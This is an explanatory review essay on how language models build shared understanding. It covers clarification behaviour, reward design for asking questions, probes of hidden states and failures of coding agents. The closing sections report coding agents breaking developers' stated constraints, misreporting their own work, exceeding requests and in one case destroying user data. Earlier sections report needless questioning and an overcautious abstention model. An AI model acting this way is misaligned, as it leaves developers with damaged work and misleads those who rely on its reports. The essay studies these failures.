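*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, March 2026) reports results from COSMIC, a test of whether two partners can build shared meaning in conversation. The partners see the same room from different places and must answer a question that neither can answer from one view alone, such as how many shelves the room has. They can exchange messages for up to ten rounds. Human pairs answered 95 percent of the questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning switched on, answered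 72 percent correctly when paired with itself.

When the partners' reasoning went wrong in a conversation, a second model judged whether they had recovered. Human pairs recovered in 79 percent of these conversations, Gemini 3 Pro in 28 percent and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B in 8 percent. At face value, this is one of the largest differences between people and models in this debate.

However, a pair can repair a mistake only if one of them notices it. If the Answerer says "the white sofa by the door" and the Helper has mistaken that sofa for an armchair, the Helper will object to something true or accept something false. So part of the gap may come from poor vision and a poor sense of space. Sikarwar and colleagues provide two ways to estimate how much.

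One is to give a single model both views, so that it has nobody to talk to:

| Model | Wrong answers with both views and no partner | Wrong answers in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 22% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% | 47% |

If the questions that defeat the single model also defeat the pair, then about two thirds of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and three quarters of Qwen's have nothing to do with conversation. Having to talk adds ten to twelve points to the error rate, which is a real loss. People must lose some accuracy this way too, but nobody measured how well a person does with both views.

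Sikarwar and colleagues sorted the errors in 150 failed conversations by Gemini 3 Pro. Misperception, such as missing an object or getting its colour wrong, made up 20 percent. Another 34 percent were errors of geometry, such as mixing up the partner's left with one's own. The remaining 46 percent were failures to match objects between the two partners' views, in which the partners treated two lamps as one, counted one lamp twice, or used a description that fitted several objects. This last group is closest to a failure of grounding, though a person with poor eyesight would make some of the same mistakes.

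A model with many wrong answers is also bound to have a low repair rate, because a conversation that goes wrong and doesn't recover usually ends in a wrong answer. To separate repair from accuracy, researchers could blur the pictures for human pairs until they were right only 72 percent of the time, then see whether they still recovered more often than Gemini 3 Pro. They might, because people also talked differently. Human pairs mentioned several objects at the start, quickly settled on a few and stopped bringing up new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro kept introducing objects to the end. Human conversations averaged 200 words, and the models' averaged 438.

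Poor vision may also have affected the games with tangrams, since *TRACE* reports that models vary sharply in how well they match even a single description to the right figure. An agent can identify a manager's files by name, without relying on vision, so it might repair misunderstandings about them more often than Gemini 3 Pro did with sofas and lamps. COSMIC does not address this possibility.

### Who does the work in real chats

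Chat logs avoid the problem because most requests to chatbots involve no pictures. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. A model labelled each message by its role in mutual understanding, such as asking what the other party meant, correcting a misunderstanding or asking a follow-up question.

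| | People with a chatbot | People with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages that correct or restate a request | 23% | 7% |
| User's messages that clarify or ask for clarification | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's messages that do so | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant's messages that answer more than was asked | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues stress that chatbots clarify only a third as often as their users do, but the human assistants clarified no more often than the chatbots. Users of human assistants had much less to correct, perhaps because their requests were simpler, and the researchers warn that the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The clearest difference, shown in the last row, is that chatbots tended to cover several possible intentions in one long answer and leave the user to pick. GPT-5 did something similar when it described a tangram in 58 words.

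Users were also more likely to correct or restate a request if they had just done so. In WildChat, 12 percent of conversations had a correction or restatement at the first opportunity. After one such message, the chance that the user's next message would be another was 30 percent. Early failures may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout, and the logs aren't enough to tell which. The logs are also old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) dates the WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when the models were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

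In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations between people about emotional support, language lessons and giving to charity. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of the expert's messages from the conversation up to that point. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to check understanding, acknowledge what the other person had said or ask a follow-up question.

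This result is useful now because it varied so much between versions of a model. In the conversations about emotional support, people asked a follow-up question in 28 percent of their messages. The chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in 11 percent, but another version, tuned for following single instructions, did so in 29 percent. The two versions came from the same family and were presumably trained on much the same text. An inability shared by all language models therefore doesn't explain why the chat version asked so few questions.

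The researchers blame training on people's preferences, which may reward a complete answer over a question. Their own test gave mixed results. When a Mistral model received this training, its follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 percent of messages, but its acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 percent. There is a strong case that training shapes these habits, but a weaker one that preference training is at fault.

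### Training a model to use fewer words

If training can take such habits away, it may also be able to put them in. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tried this in October 2025 with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. They had one copy play director and another play matcher in simulated games with four pictures. For each target the director wrote four descriptions, and the matcher guessed from each of them. The researchers then picked out the best description, u*:

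u* = the shortest description from which the matcher chose the right picture

The director was trained to prefer u*, the shortest description that worked, to every description that was longer or that failed. Suppose it wrote "a dancer leaping with one arm up", "leaping dancer" and "dancer", and only the last one failed. Training then favours "leaping dancer" over the other two. Later in the game, once the matcher has seen "leaping dancer" go with that picture, "dancer" may be enough, and training favours it instead. The model learns to shorten its descriptions over time because shorter ones start to work, without being told to do so.

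The trained model then played with people, who only listened and chose.

| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Change in length over the game | −41% | −29% |
| Change in listeners' success over the game | +16% | +27% |

By the end of the game, people responded faster to descriptions from the model rewarded for both success and brevity than to those from models without this training. Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model trained only for success was understood more often, but its messages got 7 percent longer over the game. A model trained only for brevity became so terse that a GPT-5-mini listener did little better than guessing.

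People understood these names even though they came from games between two models. This counts against the view that models and people see things too differently to share a vocabulary. But the test was easier than the one GPT-5 faced, because it used four pictures instead of ten and the model never had to interpret a name that a person had invented. For the tangrams, the researchers had also trained the part of the model that handles images on people's descriptions of such figures, because otherwise it could not tell them apart in words. In effect, this training gave the model some human biases before the games began.

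The human directors in the same study differed from one another. Some shortened their descriptions and stuck to them, as textbooks describe. Others stayed wordy and kept changing their wording, and listeners were slower to respond to them too. Some people therefore share GPT-5's habit of starting afresh with a long description.

Whether a gap that training closes was ever a difference in kind depends on what "difference in kind" means. A few thousand simulated games closed the gap without giving Gemma a body or a childhood, so it can't have been the sort of difference that Bender and Koller or the followers of Wittgenstein have in mind. Gemma had lacked a reason to be brief. Speaking takes effort for people, and Jones and colleagues point out that nothing equivalent applies to a model unless someone builds it in.

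The difference may still matter a great deal to the manager. Her colleague began calling the folder "the swamp" without being trained to, and she can't retrain her agent, even if more training could enable it to form pacts. She can more easily write the name down for it. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) sets out a more careful version of this, in which a system keeps separate records of the names a pair has settled on, the ones still under discussion and the ones they have rejected. So far it has been tried only on a system in the listener's role. An agent with such a list could clear out the right folder when she asks it to clear out "the swamp", and she might not care whether that counts as a pact.

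One could test whether a trained model has learned to make pacts or only to shorten its descriptions by replacing its listener halfway through a game. A model that tracks what each partner knows would go back to "a dancer leaping with one arm up" for the newcomer. A model that has only learned to keep late descriptions brief would say "dancer", even though the newcomer had not heard the full description.

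## Whether models ask when they are unsure

An agent that doesn't know which folder the manager calls "the swamp" can still clear out the right one if it asks her. It has to notice that her words don't identify the folder, and then ask instead of guessing. People do this constantly in conversation. A model might fail at either step, and each failure would need a different remedy.

### Ambiguous questions that get an answer anyway

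In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate test, they answered the questions, and another model checked whether each reply contained a clarification question.

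| | Calls an ambiguous question ambiguous | Calls a clear question ambiguous | Asks about an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
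| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Most of the models identified well over half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but each asked for clarification on fewer than one in twenty. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity without showing it. (The paper's text gives both Claude models as version 3.5, but an appendix lists version 4.5.)

The middle column makes the "knowing" look weaker. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its verdict is almost useless for telling them apart. Claude Sonnet separated the two kinds best, with a gap of only 24 points. The prompt for this test described several sorts of ambiguity and instructed the models to list any alternative readings, which probably encouraged them to find some. People might do the same, but none were tested. In the other test, the prompt instructed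 the models to answer, and a wrong guess about Annie had no consequences.

When the researchers added Wikipedia passages about the topic, the models answered more accurately, and those that had asked for clarification most often did so less. Claude Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent. Yet passages about the musical don't reveal which version the user had in mind. This result matters more for agents, because an agent that can read every file in the manager's folder may still lack the one fact that only she can supply.

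A model can't ask about an ambiguity it doesn't detect. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings that an input permits from those that a particular model can generate, which may be fewer. If a prompt mentions Annie and the model has information about only one Annie, it has no reason to ask which one is meant. The same is true of a colleague who doesn't know that the firm has two projects with the same name.

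### A reliable speaker and an unreliable one

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task in which guessing carries a risk. The model follows written instructions to build structures from coloured blocks on a grid, and replies with coordinates. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, an instruction might ask for a stack of three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of it. People naturally assume, without any practice, that these two are also blue.

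Two imaginary speakers each give 20 instructions, of which 8 are complete and 12 leave something out. Pragmatic Pia omits only what the context supplies, so the natural assumption about what is missing is always right. With Literal Lisa, that assumption is right in 4 of the 12 cases. After each attempt the model receives the structure the speaker wanted, so it can learn how far to rely on the assumption for each speaker.

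In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. When instructions were complete, they were right more than 95 percent of the time and almost fully confident with both speakers. When instructions were incomplete, their confidence ratings were lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.3 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1 also built what the context suggested less often with Lisa (79 percent of the time) than with Pia (98 percent). So at least two of the three models detected that Lisa's omissions were risky, though people's confidence differed more between the speakers than any model's did.

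The second experiment replaced the ratings with points. A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, which costs 5 points and gets a correct answer. Suppose it has a probability p of guessing right:

guessing: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

asking: 10 − 5 = 5

Assuming the model builds correctly once it has the answer, asking is better when 20p − 10 is less than 5, that is, when p is below 0.75. With Pia, p is 1, so guessing earns 10 and asking earns only 5. With Lisa, following the context gives p = 4/12, so guessing loses about 3.3 points on average, while asking earns 5. Asking is also better than guessing against the context, because even a guess that fitted all eight of Lisa's other cases would be right only 67 percent of the time.

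A good player would therefore find out who is who, then question Lisa but not Pia. None of the models did this. The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming 40 instructions per session.

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |
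| Perfect player who knows the speakers | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |

GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence to the speaker more than the other models had, but it rarely asked questions. Gemini asked about nearly every gap. It could have learned from Pia's answers that it didn't need to ask her, because they always confirmed what the context suggested, but it kept asking despite the penalty. It also built 14 percent of the structures wrongly even though it had almost all the missing information, and it ended up with fewer points than the model that never asked. In a pilot with no penalty for questions, models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so a penalty can change how much they ask, but it didn't make them choose whom to ask.

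The three models asked 168 questions in all, which implies only four sessions each. Claude's slight preference for questioning Lisa could easily be chance.

Bila and colleagues compare the models with people from an earlier study that used the same instructions. Those people asked questions on 37.1 percent of Lisa's trials and 27.5 percent of Pia's. By the same count, over all 20 instructions, Claude asked questions on 47.5 percent of Lisa's trials and 42.5 percent of Pia's, and Gemini on 60 and 59 percent. People distinguished between the speakers more than the models did.

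But these figures cover only the half of the sample, 40 people, who asked at least one question. Including the other half would lower the rates to about 19 and 14 percent. Participants also got no answers to their questions and lost no points for asking. Their questions show whom they doubted, which is some evidence that people act on their doubts about a speaker, but not that they would choose their questions wisely if asking lost them points. The half who asked nothing behaved much like GPT-5.1, though they had good reason not to ask, since they would get no answers.

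### Agents that ask too much or too little

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took long tasks from three benchmarks, deleted one or two pieces of information from each, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew what was missing. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each agent used the tool.

| | Using connected software | Office work | Repairing code |
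|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

Asking could be very useful. On code repair, the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 69 to 91 percent when it could ask questions. But a model acting as judge found needless questions in 38 percent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, the highest rate of the five agents tested. The same judge found that Gemini 3 Flash most often asked too little.

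GPT-5.2 asked questions in at least four fifths of its attempts, while GPT-5.1 asked one question across 160 instructions. The tasks were very different, and only the block game penalized questions. Still, as with the two versions of GPT-3.5, an ability that all language models lack can't explain why one model asked far more often than the other.

A sentence in the prompt about the user also changed how many questions an agent asked. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When it was told that the user was very busy, it asked 124, and the benefit it got from asking fell by about a third. A new employee would also hesitate to interrupt a busy manager.

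GPT-4.1's results depended heavily on the setting. It almost never asked about ambiguous trivia, yet it ranked second, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test that penalizes models for unnecessary turns. K2-Think V2 usually worked out what the user wanted in that test, but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) reports that open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, asked nothing about a user's hidden goals unless prompted to. This is weak evidence that they are reluctant to ask, because the prompt told them to name the goals.

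To ask at the right moment, a model must also be less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, had models pick out one of three colour grids from a speaker's description and told them to ask if they were unsure. GPT-5-mini asked in 6 percent of the easiest rounds and 17 percent of the harder ones. When it did not have the option to ask, it got 91 percent of all rounds right, but only 71 percent of the rounds in which it had asked when given the option, so it tended to ask where it was more likely to be wrong.

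Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked a question in about a quarter of rounds, regardless of how hard they were, and only 42 percent of its questions related to what made the round difficult. When a speaker said that the middle square was dark purple, the model asked which grid the speaker meant, which was what it was supposed to work out. After one of the researchers answered all 116 of its questions, its accuracy on those rounds fell from 78 to 74 percent. Asking more often would not help this model unless it also learned to use the answers.

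In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 more often held back from placing a piece when their estimates were more spread out. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, and nearly all of the questions the models asked named the confusing piece. But the uncertainty signal was too weak to trigger a question reliably, and the other two models asked too rarely to tell whether they did so at the right moments.

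### What training rewards

Like the researchers who counted GPT-3.5's follow-up questions, Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards a full answer over a question.

Training can strongly favor guessing over asking. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and r for a question. A model that would be right with probability p gets an average reward of p by answering, so answering is better whenever p is greater than r. If a program checks only final answers and no user is there to reply, r is zero, and even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right is better than a question. The manager would set r much higher for anything involving signed contracts.

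Raters didn't write the prompt, so they may also fail to see that a question was needed. A rater who reads "old" as "unchanged for a year" will approve of an agent that read it the same way.

Experiments show that small changes to the rewards affect this balance. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to abstain when it can't answer a question and to say what is missing. Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model became far too cautious, and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of that accuracy.

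Training can also unintentionally teach a model to ask fewer questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested several training methods on dialogues that sometimes needed two or three questions. In one run of a widely used method called GRPO, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice dialogues. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the dialogues that needed more. This didn't happen in other runs of the same method.

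These results make the explanation plausible but don't prove that it accounts for GPT-5.1's silence. The mixed results of preference training on the Mistral model also suggest that the effect depends on what the raters preferred.

### Teaching a model when to ask

If rewards can suppress clarifying questions, other rewards should be able to encourage them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions about financial tables, with one reward for the timing of its clarifying questions and another for their usefulness. In a typical ambiguous case, the user wants a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

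The reward for timing relies on labels that mark each question as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward for usefulness measures how much the user's reply helps. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with the reply and without it:

gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

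The question "Which period are you asking about?" raises this probability because the user replies with the year, while replies to "Could you provide more context?" tend to leave it about the same.

Li and colleagues then removed each reward in turn. They also rewarded all four versions below for accurate final answers. The last column shows how much each version's answers overlapped with the correct ones.

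| Extra rewards | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and usefulness | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |
| Usefulness only | 17% | 4% | 0.736 |
| Timing only | 76% | 17% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.683 |

The model never asked clarifying questions before this training, but began to after about 22 hours on eight processors. The model trained with both rewards gave the best answers but asked too often. Only 16 percent of the questions in the data are ambiguous, so at these rates about six in ten of its clarifying questions would concern requests that were already clear.

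The method also needs someone to label requests as ambiguous in advance, which is hard to do for the manager's folder. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, avoid such labels by measuring what a question is worth. From the same point in a conversation, they run several continuations in which the agent asks and several in which it carries on:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

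In the block game, the value of asking is 5 − (20p − 10), or 15 − 20p. A question to Pia is therefore worth −5 points, and a question to Lisa is worth about 8.3. A small second model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero.

A question can yield information and still have no value by this measure. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking about a deadline could settle the choice. The value also depends on the agent's skill, since an answer doesn't help an agent that can't use it. Because that skill changes during training, Huang and colleagues keep re-estimating the values.

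In all ten test settings, the method did better with the small model Qwen3-4B than every alternative tested. On travel planning, it succeeded 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent for the next best method and 26.7 percent for the untrained model. It correctly identified whether an instruction lacked something important 84 percent of the time, up from 66 percent without training.

Both methods learned from simulated users who answered accurately, and *CLEAT* has to replay the same conversation many times, which real users would not tolerate. Real users may also misread the question or not know the answer. For example, the manager may not have thought about the contracts until the agent asks.

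### What a question does to the person who answers it

A good question gives the agent information, but it also gives the user the impression that they were understood. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of the people two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation without asking.

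Each person saw three recommendations, each three paragraphs long, and two of them broke a stated requirement. In the smart lock task, the lock had to be in place within a week. If someone said they would rather install it themselves, the faulty version recommended a lock they could install, but delivery would take two weeks.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
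| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Rating of how well the assistant understood them, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both correct and flawed. The gap between the acceptance rates for the two kinds stayed about the same, so people had become more willing to agree but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Their ratings of general trust in the assistant didn't change significantly, but they felt less need to double-check.

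The effect was concentrated on the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60 percent of recommendations when the flaw concerned one of those topics and 43 percent when it didn't. They seem to have treated a topic as settled once they had discussed it. The paragraphs on those topics may instead have been more appealing because they followed the preferences people had just expressed. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

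People in the experiment also let errors pass. At the end, the researchers pointed out each flaw and asked whether the participant had noticed it. Participants had kept 24 percent of the faulty paragraphs when they said they had noticed the flaw, and 90 percent when they had only suspected that something was wrong. Some may have overstated in hindsight how much they had noticed, and nothing in their own lives depended on the choice. Even so, people, like models, sometimes notice a problem without speaking up about it.

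People also let misunderstandings pass. Listeners who misunderstood Keysar and Henly's ambiguous sentences felt as sure as those who understood them, and people who do have a doubt may not raise it when it doesn't seem to matter for what they are doing. The manager and the agent, however, may have different ideas of what matters. If the agent asks whether to archive or delete, and she says "archive", she may not check whether the contracts the lawyers need this week have been archived too.

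## Whether models act on what they have understood

Suppose the agent asks whether to archive or delete the files, the manager answers "archive", and the agent deletes them anyway. It may have misunderstood "archive" to mean "clear out". Or it may have known what she wanted and done something else, much as the models that called a trivia question ambiguous still answered it without asking what was meant. To tell these cases apart, researchers have looked for ways to find out what a model has understood without relying only on its actions.

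### Reading intent from a model's internal states

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, known as hidden states, which the next layer takes as its input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(sender wants recognition) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

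Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives about 0.88. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples, adjusting w and b until it sorts them correctly. They then test it on new examples. Because the probe can only multiply by weights and add, its success suggests that the model had already computed most of the distinction.

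In July 2026 Kwon used probes on messages in which someone shares something they made. Each message ends the same way, for instance "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The sentence before this ending shows whether the sender is proud and wants recognition, or wants blunt criticism. The probe reads the hidden state just before the model replies.

A probe could score well just by learning that the word "blunt" goes with criticism. To prevent this, Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each wish, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that relied on word counts scored 0.48 on the unseen phrasings, which is about chance. The probe scored 1.00 on all six open models. In the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24, which suggests that the model builds up the distinction as it processes the message.

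In a harder version, the sender never says whether they want appreciation or scrutiny. A birdhouse made as a birthday present for the sender's mother calls for appreciation, and one going into a portfolio calls for scrutiny. Probes classified between 87 and 95 percent of these messages correctly, compared with 65 percent using word count alone. Birthday messages are also warmer in tone, so a probe might detect warmth instead. Kwon checked this by training probes on warm messages and testing them on neutral ones, where they scored between 0.63 and 0.83. The probes had picked up something besides warmth, but it carried over imperfectly to the neutral messages.

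### A gap in three of the six models

Qwen2.5-3B followed the wish for recognition only 65 percent of the time and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. Kwon then tried steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden state while it writes. The numbers came from a probe's weights and pushed the state towards "wants recognition". The table shows how often each model followed the wish.

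| | Default | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The top three models had a clear gap between what a probe could read from them and what they did. The others mostly followed the wish without steering, and steering improved them too little to rule out chance. Size doesn't fully explain this difference, since Phi-3.5-mini is nearly as small as Qwen2.5-3B.

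An explicit instruction worked almost as well as steering, raising Qwen2.5-3B's score to 93 percent. But a vague request to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45 percent. Kwon suggests that the model interpreted this request as permission to help.

Steering also made the models less likely to criticise when asked to. When Kwon applied the same push to messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies containing any fell from 77 to 7 percent in one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 in another, and from 68 to 42 in Llama. A model that had begun to act on its understanding would have praised the proud senders and criticised the others, but the steered Qwen models treated nearly everyone as if they wanted praise. Random pushes of the same strength had less effect, so the direction does have something to do with intent, but the experiment does not show that Kwon had reconnected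 the model's understanding to its behaviour.

It is also debatable whether a tip about a birdhouse is a failure. Kwon accepts that honouring the wish isn't always best, since a kind reader might offer a gentle suggestion. People also give each other unwanted advice, but nobody tested how often they would do so in response to these messages.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

Kwon's main result covers only one contrast, in small models that were already old by 2026. Kwon also tested whether a sender wants support or practical help. Probes could still detect which the sender wanted with 71 to 86 percent accuracy, but pushing the models' hidden states in random directions changed the replies as much as pushing them in the learned direction. Researchers cannot run such tests on the strongest commercial models unless the developers give them access to hidden states.

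A probe may also find information that the model never uses. Pushing Qwen2.5-3B's state at layer 24, where the probe was perfect, barely changed its behaviour, and pushing worked only from about layer 28. Perhaps the model represents the wish first and uses it later, as Kwon proposes, but the pattern at layer 24 could equally be a by-product that affects nothing. Kwon notes that probes also find many features that models do act on at earlier layers than those where pushing works, so the gap between layers can't show which explanation is right.

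How much a probe's accuracy shows also depends on what it is compared with. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), probes predicted which ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. The best probe was right 83.8 percent of the time. That is a large improvement on the 65 percent achieved by always giving the most common answer overall, but a smaller one on the 77.4 percent achievable by knowing only how often the model avoided each ingredient.

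*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a larger gap in medicine. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated dangerous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2 percent, while the model's written answers flagged only 45.1 percent of the dangers. The first figure is the chance that the probe ranks a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, and the second is the share of dangerous cases flagged. A doctor could rank patients perfectly by risk and still miss half the emergencies by setting the threshold for raising an alarm too high. Unlike Kwon, the researchers could not correct the errors by intervening on the model's internal states.

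In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the wall blocked its way. Editing the model's hidden states gave the researchers little control over its moves, but inserting reasoning the model had written for a different decision changed them readily. The researchers conclude that some failures occur in turning information into action, but concede that their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

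With larger models, researchers can at least compare the written reasoning with the final answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) did this for cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision left it out. Some of these models had listed several treatments and then asked for more information. Listing the right option is weaker evidence of knowledge than choosing it, so the gap between what the models knew and what they decided is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

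### Broken instructions in coding sessions

These experiments don't show how often people meet either kind of failure at work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 in which developers used agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what a developer had said or meant and the developer objected.

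| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% |

These are shares of 16,118 episodes, not of sessions, so they don't show how often a session goes wrong. They add up to more than 100 percent because about 30 percent of the episodes had more than one label.

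In a typical misreading, a developer asked whether they could paginate a web page, and the agent added endless scrolling. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues attribute 44 percent of the misreadings to a gap in the developer's request, which fits the continuity view well. When agents broke constraints, by contrast, they kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or expanded a minimal database change into a full migration.

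GPT-5.4 found the episodes, discarded almost half of them for lack of evidence and labelled the rest. Two experts judged 93 percent of a sample to be genuine. In another sample, GPT-5.4 matched the experts' agreed labels 84 percent of the time for what the agent had done, but only 72 percent of the time for the cause. The experts themselves, working independently, gave the same label for the cause in only 65 percent of cases.

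So the causes deserve less weight than the table. About 74 percent of the broken constraints are attributed to "instruction-following failure", a label the codebook applies when there is no sign of ambiguity, lost context or another specific cause. The label means that the agent didn't comply with a clear instruction, for whatever reason, so it doesn't prove that the agent understood the instruction and disobeyed it.

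Misreading is also hard to tell apart from disobeying. In one published example, an agent destroyed user data by changing a login system, then nearly did so again. GPT-5.4 labelled this a broken constraint, a category meant for instructions that developers have stated outright, although it wrote in its description that the agent should have inferred this one. Some of the 38 percent may therefore be misreadings. Mittal and colleagues sorted complaints on Reddit and found that only 13 percent involved breaches of explicit instructions, so the share depends heavily on who is complaining and how researchers categorize the complaints.

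Episodes per developer message became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's rules, which is harder to measure.

### Why breaking a clear rule is not a loss in transmission

The manager has to put her wish into words, and the agent has to interpret those words and then act on its interpretation. If she writes "keep the contracts", almost no uncertainty remains about what she wants done with them, and an agent with any sensible prior will read her correctly. If it then deletes them anyway, it already had the information it needed about her wish, so clearer wording or more background can't correct the failure.

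Extending the channel to include the agent's actions would make the continuity view uninformative about misunderstanding, because the view would then be true of any failure. A defender could call every deleted contract noise, but would also have to count an employee's theft of petty cash as a loss in transmission.

A model sometimes breaks a rule because the harness has cut that rule from the model's input. Chat logs usually don't show what the harness removed, so Tang and colleagues may have counted some of these cases as failures to follow instructions.

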